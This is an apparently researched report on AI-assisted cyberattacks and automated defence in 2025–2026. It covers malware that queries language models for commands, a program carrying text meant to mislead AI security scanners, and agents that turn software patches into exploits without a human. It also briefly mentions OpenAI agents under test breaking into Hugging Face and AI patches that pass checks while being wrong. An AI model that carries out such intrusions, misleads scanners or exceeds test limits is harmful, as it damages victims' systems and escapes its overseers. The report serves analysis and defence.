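Other experts were more alarmed. Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit organisation for AI security, told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model that had completed AISI's simulated company attack. His reason was that the worm needed only a modest model that anyone can download. That model is now out of date. Faulty code caused most of the worm's failed break-ins, and newer open-weight models write better code, so the worm would probably do better on the same network today. How well it would do against active defenders is much harder to predict, because they would also have newer models.

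*Whetstones* (2026), a study of malicious software and defences that adapt to each other, similarly criticises earlier research for testing adaptive attackers against a detector that never changed. Its August 2026 review of the evidence found no self-evolving malware that had succeeded at scale outside the laboratory, and found that people still ran the most advanced intrusions. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, told TechTarget that attackers were more likely in the near term to use AI to improve individual parts of an attack, such as choosing an exploit or writing a deceptive email.

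## Attack systems that Google found in use, 2025–2026

The August 2026 review in *Whetstones* found no self-evolving malware succeeding at scale. Since then, Google has published several accounts of attack systems that need much less human help than earlier ones. The accounts come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and reports every few months on how they use AI. The group learns about attacks from break-ins that Mandiant (Google's incident-response unit) investigates, misuse of Google's Gemini model, and servers that attackers leave exposed to the internet.

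These sources don't give Google a representative sample of attackers. Gemini's records don't cover hackers who use another model, and a hacker who leaves a server exposed is probably careless in other ways. The reports are good evidence that a kind of attack exists, but weaker evidence of how common it is or what the most careful attackers can do.

### Malware that queries a language model

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, described the first malware the team had seen that used a language model while running. It listed five programs and marked each as experimental or observed in operations.

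| Program | Purpose | Role of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Stealing documents and system information | A model wrote the commands it ran | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Stealing developers' access tokens | AI tools on the victim's own computer searched for more secrets | Observed in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Giving an attacker remote control | It carried fixed text meant to mislead AI security scanners | Observed in operations |
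| PROMPTFLUX | Installing itself and spreading to shared drives | Gemini was to rewrite its code to avoid antivirus software | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Locking files for ransom | A model wrote parts of the program as it ran | Experimental |

In June 2025, Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, the first program of this kind that it had seen in a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. While posing as an image generator, the program asked a model for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents. It then ran the commands, without needing a person to write or approve them, and sent the results to the attackers.

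PROMPTSTEAL sent the model fixed requests and ran the answers "blindly", as Google Threat Intelligence Group puts it. It never told the model what had happened, so it couldn't ask for a better command if one failed. The model might word its answers differently each time, which could make the program harder to recognise, but these differences weren't a response to the target. Google didn't say how many computers the program infected or how many documents it took.

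The program also depended on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and run AI models. Its model has 32 billion parameters, far too many to hide in a small piece of malware, so the program sent its requests to a copy on Hugging Face, probably using stolen access tokens. Although the model is open-weight, Hugging Face could have cut off this malware by cancelling the tokens.

QUIETVAULT avoided that problem by using AI tools that the victim had already installed. The attackers needed no model or account of their own, so a developer looking for suspicious accounts would have found only the victim's.

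PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the popular idea of malware that evolves. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. In the samples Google examined, however, the programmer had disabled a self-modification function, and the malware couldn't break into a network or device. Google shut down the accounts and other resources associated with it.

Even if PROMPTFLUX had worked, it would have changed its appearance without necessarily getting better at anything. Evolution requires selection as well as variation, and the rewriting process would have given Gemini no information about whether antivirus software had caught the previous version. If thousands of copies had spread, antivirus software might have provided that selection, because only copies it missed would have survived to be rewritten. But each rewrite could also have removed whatever had helped the previous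 version hide.

### From proofs of concept to a working feedback loop

The next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, made more modest claims. It covered the last quarter of 2025 and reported that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. It also reported early proofs of concept. One of these, HONESTCUE, requested code from Gemini to help it avoid detection, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Someone had tested it on the chat service Discord. Google concluded that state-backed groups had not yet achieved a "paradigm shift".

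By 11 May 2026, the evidence included a program with a real feedback loop. That month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group, examines PROMPTSPY, Android malware discovered by the security company ESET. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or swipe at a particular place, and the malware carries it out, so the attackers don't have to watch the screen or choose each tap.

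Phone makers arrange menus differently, so a script that always tapped the same spot would fail on many phones. Lukáš and colleagues' simulated attacker failed for a similar reason when the network's addresses changed. PROMPTSPY adapts at run time by reading the layout it finds, although it is usually adapting to the variety of phones rather than to a defender.

The only known use of this loop was to keep the malware from being closed, although Google thinks the makers designed it for a wider range of tasks. The operators could remotely replace the malware's access keys for Gemini, so cancelling one key might not have stopped it for long. Google disabled the resources behind the malware and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store, but did not say how many phones were infected.

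In the same report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group that used two AI agent tools against a technology company in Japan and a well-known cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One of the tools, Hexstrike, kept a growing record of the target's systems and chose the next scanning tool based on what it had found. The other, Strix, looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. People chose the targets and deployed the tools, and Google judged that the agents needed little supervision after that. Google reported no theft or damage.

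Hexstrike's record would help only against the same target, as with the notes that copies of the Toronto worm shared. Google didn't report that the agent became better at attacking the next target.

Attackers also used AI to prepare attacks. Google was highly confident that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw let someone with a valid password bypass the second login check on a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped them.

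The evidence for AI's role was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that the model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Either way, the finished exploit was a fixed script that couldn't adapt during an attack.

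Hackers linked to Russia used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. A model had padded both with useless code to make them look harmless. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. Google calls such programs "AI-enabled", but these had even less to do with adaptation, because the model was used only before the attack.

### A credential theft in under six hours

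*GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 8 September 2026) describes a case in which agents did much more of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, attackers who Google suspects were after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used them to steal credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from other organisations. SecurityBrief Asia reports that they planned, built and ran the credential-theft operation in less than six hours.

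The attackers built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for a set of agents. The agents dealt with technical problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). CyberInsider adds that they managed the scans and fixed errors as they arose. People chose the goal, gained initial access and supplied the instructions.

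The agents got most of their feedback from their own tools. If a scan failed, an agent could read the error and correct it, whereas an ordinary script might have stopped until a person fixed it. This adaptation was useful, but it doesn't show that the agents could outwit a defender. Changing addresses may have helped them get past a block, although a fixed script can also change addresses. Their traffic also looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own systems.

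Google says the operation compromised thousands of credentials. Even 2,000 in six hours, including the time spent planning and building the system, would average more than five a minute. A stolen credential is useful only if it still works and gives access to something valuable, so the thefts could lead to anywhere from very few break-ins to thousands.

The building time may be the most important figure. Klein called building the framework the hardest part of the 2025 campaign with Claude, but these attackers did that work in less than six hours. Their task was easier, since they were collecting credentials wherever they could find them rather than working through chosen networks. Still, if a usable system takes only an afternoon to build, the effort required no longer keeps many attackers out.

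John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that criminals would "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to." Anthropic took two weeks to detect the 2025 campaign, and a similar delay would be far too long to interrupt a six-hour operation.

Google also found an exposed server running a platform called Recon, which could organise and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. CyberInsider reports that folders on the server held instructions, knowledge files and a memory for AI agents. Automatic validation could catch invented passwords, which the hackers who used Claude had to check for by hand.

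In a third case, a suspected Chinese espionage group tried and failed to build an agent that would observe a target, reason about what to do and carry out the early steps of an intrusion. Google disabled the resources the group was using.

Other attackers had started stealing the computing power that such agents need. SiliconANGLE reports that one suspected Chinese group appeared to be running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI developer could see its requests. The Toronto team never showed its worm running on stolen processors for a week, but human hackers were already finding ways to run models at their victims' expense. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that some victims were billed more than $100,000 in one day and that the largest total was $1 million.

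Google reported that, as of September, it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used on real targets. CyberInsider gives a narrower version of this statement, that nobody had used a system that both discovered and exploited zero-days from start to finish without people. How much changed in the next report depends partly on which version is correct.

### exploit_agent and the information in a patch

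On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes exploit_agent, a system that investigators found on an exposed server. The system connected several AI agents to leading commercial models and to models running on the attackers' own machines.

A software patch protects users who install it, but it also reveals the flaw it fixes. To exploit this, exploit_agent continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, inferred which flaw the patch had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that this happened "without a human in the loop for the first time."

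Comparing the versions of a program before and after a security update is far easier than searching the whole program for an unknown flaw. If the update changes 200 lines in a program of 500,000, the system has to study only 0.04% of the code, and the flaw is probably there. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google expects attackers to find this method more efficient than hunting for zero-days.

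Unlike PROMPTSPY, exploit_agent got its most important feedback from software makers, before it contacted a target. Google's findings don't show whether it could also change its plan when a particular website blocked its attack. As described, it adapts between engagements, like the retrained drones in Ukraine, but without human involvement or retraining its model.

This could keep an attack useful for much longer. Suppose such a system adds one working exploit a week. Each exploit works on 8% of websites at first, no website is vulnerable to more than one, and half of the sites that are still vulnerable install the patch each week. The system can break into 8% of websites in the first week, 12% in the second, 14% in the third and 15% in the fourth. After that, its reach would stay close to 16% if it kept adding an exploit each week, but would halve every week if it stopped.

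It never exceeds 16% in this example, because old exploits lose their value as fast as new ones arrive. A growing collection of exploits therefore doesn't make the system self-improving unless the system also uses its experience to write better exploits or write them faster.

The known targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that Google based its description of the attackers on Russian comments in their files. Riley quotes one that tells the user to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat." That sounds like a chatbot's instruction to its user. If so, the comment shows which language the operator used with the chatbot, but little else about the operator. Google did not name a group or state.

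The server also held stolen data and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder return to a website. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers. The data shows that someone had stolen from real victims, but not how much of the theft exploit_agent carried out, since a person could have used the other scripts. Matthews notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had breached. A comment in the system's settings described it as a "pilot".

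### Speed and broken exploits

Other events in the same report suggest how little time defenders might have against such a system. In late August 2026, attackers used two zero-days together against PaperCut print-management servers. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. A separate campaign began four days after disclosure. According to Riley, it hit hundreds of organisations and probably used exploits written with the help of AI. In one case, the attackers gained control of an organisation's central accounts within minutes of getting in.

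That campaign is the clearest sign of large-scale harm in the November findings, but it does not clearly show that AI acted autonomously. AI may have written the exploits while people directed the attack. An ordinary script can also take over a poorly protected network in minutes.

Many exploits that AI writes don't work. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October release of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. An automated system can try a large number of exploits even if most fail, although each failure may leave a trace. Defenders lose time finding the few that are dangerous.

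### Testing tools turned on real networks

Most of the attackers in the November findings used existing penetration-testing tools, which security teams use to break into their own networks and find weak points. Newer versions contain AI agents, and many are open source, so anyone can download and change them.

Google saw one attacker use CAIRN, a tool of this kind, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another built a customised platform from a tool called PentAGI and used it between late August and early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Riley describes such tools as automating "discrete steps" of an intrusion, which implies that people still connected those steps.

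These cases provide the most direct evidence of run-time adaptation in real intrusions. Markovic writes that the tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics according to what the target returns. The available accounts of the CAIRN and PentAGI cases don't report what, if anything, the attackers stole. The PentAGI platform's long list of targets is weak evidence of how well it worked, because attackers can scan an organisation without breaking into it.

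A third tool, ARTEX, attracted the most attention. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advised organisations on resisting intrusions that use ARTEX and similar tools. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The FBI, unlike Google, sells no security products, so its warning is useful support for the claim that attackers are using these tools.

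*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across different kinds of systems. The agents relied on standard tools and left distinctive traces. Dekel and Fakterman tracked the campaigns for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Google likewise says that these systems "trade stealth for velocity". An agent that tries many things quickly produces unusual traffic, and the code it writes can have a recognisable style. The Toronto worm was noisy too. But investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks than quiet ones, so the published cases may make AI attacks seem noisier than they are. Google expects later systems to be stealthier. Even a noisy attack can succeed if it ends before anyone reads the alarm.

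### What Google's Stage 5 requires

Google divides its timeline of attackers' use of language models into stages of increasing maturity. The threat has now reached Stage 5, according to *Google*, an article in The Hill (Mancini, 2026). At this stage, AI models carry out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" (parts of an attack, such as surveying a target, breaking in and taking data) with at least one human operator involved.

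As Mancini describes Stage 5, an attack can reach it with people still involved. The 2025 campaign that used Claude seems to qualify, because agents worked on every part of the attack after people had chosen the targets. The six-hour credential theft probably qualifies too. So reaching Stage 5 doesn't by itself show that anything new happened in autumn 2026.

With exploit_agent, no person is involved between the release of a patch and the launch of an exploit, which is new. This is more autonomy than Stage 5 requires, but over a smaller part of the attack. Otto writes that no human was in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the words he quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, not the later work of exploring the network, deciding what is valuable and removing it.

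The finding also meets Google's September test only if the test was whether anyone had used a fully automated system for finding and exploiting flaws. If the system also had to discover zero-days, exploit_agent fails, because it studied flaws that software makers had already repaired. A zero-day system would be much more dangerous, since even organisations that installed every patch immediately would be vulnerable.

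### Whether the era of autonomous attacks has arrived

In a statement accompanying the November report, Google said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived." But Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying in the same statement that attackers mostly aren't using groundbreaking methods and "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

Both statements can be true, because one is about who carries out the attack and the other is about how. An agent that runs overnight can attack thousands of websites through a well-known flaw. Exploit_agent, as Google describes it, changes little for an organisation that installs patches quickly, but the danger may have increased a great deal for one that usually takes a month and has escaped attack because no hacker had time for it.

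Google also has an interest in making the threat sound urgent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the findings and promoted Google's own AI defences alongside them. Hultquist argued that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense", which Google sells. The advice may still be sound, but Google's evidence shows only that some attacks have become faster, not that buying an AI product would stop them better than installing patches sooner.

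Between September and November 2026, Google, Unit 42 and the FBI independently described attackers using agents on real targets, which is the strongest evidence of a wider trend. According to Otto, the number of zero-days that attackers exploited also rose, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. That increase is consistent with AI helping attackers, but the count includes attacks that didn't use AI. Better detection could also have raised it, and August may have been an unusual month.

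In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test also broke into Hugging Face, an incident that Mancini says added to calls for tighter regulation.

The public evidence for fully unattended attacks is much weaker. It comes mainly from exploit_agent, a single system that its operator called a pilot, with an undisclosed number of victims. The word "era" suggests that such attacks are already common, but Google hasn't published figures showing this. A quarterly count of attempted unattended break-ins, with the share that succeeded, would be far more informative than another stage on the timeline. Google may not be able to produce one, because an intrusion by an agent using standard tools can look much like one by a person using a script.

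## Automated defence and the race to patch

Defenders have been automating their work for at least a decade. Their programs can now find many flaws and write patches in under an hour. But a patch protects nobody until someone has checked and installed it, and those steps have sped up much less.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016, DARPA held a hacking tournament in Las Vegas with no human players. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, seven computer systems competed for nearly $4 million. Each defended its own copies of the same small network services, in which the organisers had hidden flaws. The systems had to find the flaws, use them against their rivals and repair their own copies.

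Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. The final had 96 rounds, and in each round a system's score for a service was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ran from 0 to 1, and fell if a repaired service failed tests or became too slow. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service and 1 if any did. The evaluation score was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system broke into. The three scores were multiplied together, so the maximum was 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

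A system that repaired a service by replacing it scored zero on that service for one round, because the organisers wanted to simulate the harm caused by downtime. Rivals could also download the new version and search it for flaws.

Suppose a system isn't breaking into anyone else's copy of a service. It earns 2 points a round while its own copy is safe and 1 while a rival is breaking in. A repair made in advance costs it 2 points, for the lost round. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. If an attack does come, it loses 1 point in that round and 2 in the next, while it installs the repair. When the chance of a successful attack is p, repairing in advance is better only if:

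2 < 3p, or p > 2/3

Rivals broke into 20 of the 82 sets of services, or 24%. At that rate, a team loses an average of 0.73 points per service by waiting and 2 points by repairing in advance. Price and colleagues likewise found that several teams lost points by repairing services that nobody successfully attacked.

Real defenders can't copy this strategy safely. In the contest, a break-in took one point a round from the defender and ended with the repair. A real intruder may steal data in the first hour, and a later repair won't bring it back.

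Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won the contest, as DARPA (2016) confirmed after an audit. The contest showed that machines could run the whole cycle of attack and repair unaided, though not always well. At least two systems badly slowed their own services with faulty repairs. Another left broken replacements in place because its programmers had made a last-minute change that removed the code for dealing with them. One team added an obvious decoy flaw to its repaired services. Rivals could find the flaw but couldn't reach it on the contest's hardware, and several wasted attacks on it.

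### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, was closer to ordinary software maintenance. The competing systems, which could use language models, had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. Nobody attacked the systems, so the contest did not test how well they could hold off an opponent.

Seven teams reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. According to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025), the organisers had planted 63 flaws, of which the teams' systems together found 54 and repaired 43. The systems submitted their patches in 45 minutes on average. The 43 repaired flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes them as 68% of those identified.

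The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied 11 patches. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were for Java programs. The systems repaired none of the six real flaws in programs written in C, an older language common in operating systems and network equipment.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task understates the cost of a repair. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a demonstration that a flaw existed, a patch, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle of these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they repaired. This second figure is too high because seven teams were working on the same flaws, but both figures are small compared with the cost of a serious break-in.

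Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the programs and results of all seven finalists. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which belonged to the winning team. They found that reliability mattered as much as clever methods. The systems had to run for about 143 hours without human help, and those that finished second and third stopped working partway through. The flaws weren't exceptionally hard to find, since an ordinary testing tool that feeds programs random inputs could find 34 of the 63.

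Zhang and colleagues' most important finding for defenders is that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. They gave two AI agents the planted flaws, with proof that each existed, and asked for repairs. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's passing repairs and 46% of the other's. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two leading finalists did better, with about 80% of their patches correct, but two others managed only 32% and 23%. A defender who installed such patches without review would sometimes break a working program and sometimes leave the flaw open while believing it closed.

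Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an AI agent that finds and repairs software flaws. When the company announced it in October 2025, CodeMender had contributed 72 repairs to open-source projects over six months. Researchers had reviewed each repair before submitting it.

### Project Glasswing and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to Anthropic (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave Mythos to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations, adding to the roughly 50 existing partners (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

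Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

These numbers don't show that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, says it was not, and criticizes Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

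Epoch AI was far less sure how much better Mythos is than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose in May to 262% above their 2025 average. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in computing credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

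If that is right, Mythos-class models help attackers most where defenders are slowest. An attacker who reads a published patch already knows roughly where the flaw is and mainly needs an exploit. Defenders also benefit, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real without a person having to check, but they still have to repair the flaw.

### Where the repairs get stuck

Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The results come from Anthropic's May update, the Cloud Security Alliance and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

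| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models reported | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Recorded as repaired | 97 | 217 |
| Repaired, as a share of those disclosed | 6% | 4% |

There are too few people to check and fix the candidate flaws. Outside reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the November candidates, and confirmed 94% of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average.

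VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate vulnerabilities but only 15 repairs to its records since September. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it isn't neutral, but its numbers come from Anthropic's own records, which probably missed some repairs. By the end of November, the company had confirmed repairs for 629, or 12%, of the flaws it had disclosed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

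Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only this open-source work, because when Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own product, the fix never appears in Anthropic's public list. Companies can also patch their own code faster, partly because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

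### A patching window, day by day

After a patch is written, the software's maker has to test and release it. Each organisation that uses the software then has to find every computer that needs the patch, check that it won't break anything, and install it.

If a flaw becomes public on day 0, automated attacks begin on day 2, and an organisation installs the patch on day 30, it is exposed to those attacks for 28 days. How much a faster repair would help depends on what the organisation was waiting for.

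| Case | Patch available | Attacks begin | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker starts work after disclosure | Day 14 | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| AI writes that patch at once | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 16 | 14 |
| Patch was ready at disclosure | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| Same, with installation in a week | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 7 | 5 |
| Same, with installation in a day | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 1 | 0 |
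| Attackers knew of the flaw first | Day 0 | Day −4 | Day 1 | 5 |

In the first case, a faster repair halves the exposure. But software makers usually try to have a patch ready before they announce a flaw, as in the third case. Only faster installation then reduces the exposure after day 0, even if the patch takes 45 minutes to write instead of two weeks.

Suppose automated attacks break into 3% of the remaining unpatched systems each day. An organisation exposed for 28 days has a 57% chance of a break-in, compared with 14% for one exposed for five days. If attackers start a day earlier, the slow organisation's exposure grows by only 4%, from 28 days to 29. For an organisation that patches on day 3, one day after attacks would have begun, exposure doubles to two days. Faster attacks therefore remove much of the advantage of patching quickly but add little to the serious danger that slow organisations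 already face.

A patch also doesn't remove anyone who is already inside. An intruder who got in on day 5 and left a hidden way back can still use it on day 31.

Faster repairs shorten the period before day 0, when only a few people know about a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time the company waits before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The shorter deadline gives attackers less time to find the flaw in secret, but if the maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw becomes public without a patch.

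The last row of the table resembles what may have happened with the two PHP flaws that developers patched on 21 October 2026. OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026), but Amazon had recorded an attempted exploit four days before the patches came out. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026).

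### The cost of hurrying

Despite the danger of exposure, organisations don't install every patch on the first day because updates sometimes break things. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went offline. The agency called the outage routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up".

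Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report the NSA's outage for the Associated Press alongside failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration in the same week. The government and the companies found no sign of a cyberattack. Only the NSA's outage has a stated link to patching flaws that AI helped to find. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said AI agents weren't the cause. These outages are good evidence that updates can take down important systems, but weak evidence that AI has made this more common.

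If Clayton was right, the NSA, one of the world's most capable security agencies, was still dealing with the PHP patches 27 days after their release, so installing a patch on day 30 isn't a sign of unusual neglect.

The choice between patching now and testing first resembles the one the machines faced in 2016. Suppose a break-in does ten times as much harm as an outage. Installing a patch at once carries a 5% risk of an outage. Testing it until day 7 reduces that risk to 1% but leaves five days of exposure, with a 14% chance of a break-in if attackers are using the flaw. If the harm from one outage counts as 1, the expected harm from installing at once is 0.05. The expected harm from waiting is 0.01 if nobody uses the flaw and about 1.4 if somebody does, so waiting is better only if the chance that attackers will use the flaw is below about 3%.

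For most flaws, testing a patch for a week before installing it is probably worth the delay. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two, or 0.5%. That share may rise as attackers discover more of the flaws, and a system like exploit_agent, which automatically turns patches into exploits, could push it well above 3%. At that level, organisations that now test most patches for a week would be better off installing them at once and accepting more outages.

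### Defences that don't depend on the patch

Some measures limit an attack whether or not anyone knows which flaw it will use. An organisation can divide its network so that a computer in the accounts department can't connect to one in the factory. It can also stop the same administrator password from working everywhere, and require a second login check. Anthropic's May update recommends the second login check, along with secure default settings and thorough logs, because these controls work even when a patch arrives late.

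Dividing a network works best when the company also limits where each password works. Suppose an intruder takes over one of a company's 100 computers. All 100 are at risk if every machine can reach every other, but only ten are if the company has split them into ten groups of ten with no connections between groups. Administrators still need some way to reach every group, though, and if one password works in all of them and the intruder finds it, all 100 are at risk again.

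Limits on passwords would have hindered both NotPetya and the experimental worm in Toronto, since each used stolen passwords to spread. The worm's creators expected network separation to help too, but they didn't test it. In the cases described so far, nobody has compared the same attacker on the same network with and without separation. The argument for these measures is good, but their effect hasn't been measured.

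Login checks and barriers within a network have limits. The exploit that Google reported in May 2026 could bypass a second login check, and two OpenAI models got past the stronger controls on AISI's test network. A barrier between two parts of a network is itself software, with its own flaws. But it reliably forces an intruder to take more steps, each of which gives the defender another chance to notice.

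Developers can also remove code that outsiders can reach but few users need. Security specialists call the reachable part of a program its attack surface, and shrinking it removes flaws that nobody has found yet. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for ways to do this in 25 open-source projects. The researcher Halvar Flake calls shrinking the attack surface "the one thing that reliably works." CodeMender does something similar by adding automatic memory-access limits to old code, which stop a whole type of error from giving an attacker control.

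The bluntest measure is to switch the system off. After the PHP announcement, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Going offline protects against any exploit, but few hospitals or banks could do it.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

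People who think that AI favours attackers can point out that defenders have always had to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. A patch also has to work on every customer's computer without breaking anything, whereas an exploit only has to work once. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI "is not quite as good at creating patches for bugs" as at exploiting them. The rejected repairs from the AI Cyber Challenge support his view, although the agents that wrote them used a model from early 2025. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges governments to treat models like Mythos as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

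Defenders also have advantages. They can search their code before releasing it, and they often have source code and design documents that attackers lack. One repair to the original code can protect millions of users. Defenders may also get the best models first, as Glasswing's partners did. It is uncertain how long such a head start lasts, but if open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, an open rival to Mythos would appear between August and November 2026. By the end of that period, maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

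Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but only after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they repair them. During that period, the effect on security will probably vary between organisations. A large company that owns its code and installs updates within days may well become more secure. A clinic with an old scanner that no longer gets updates can only become less secure, since attackers may use better tools to write exploits for the scanner and it won't receive any patches.

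The hopeful long-term view depends on software containing a limited number of serious flaws and on defenders removing them faster than programmers add new ones. Curl, one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, is an early test because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos found only one minor flaw, which suggested that almost none were left. Anthropic later began offering open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and VulnCheck reports that curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from that service as not being vulnerabilities. That leaves up to 15 flaws that the earlier searches had missed.

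## Two forecasts of autonomous cyberweapons

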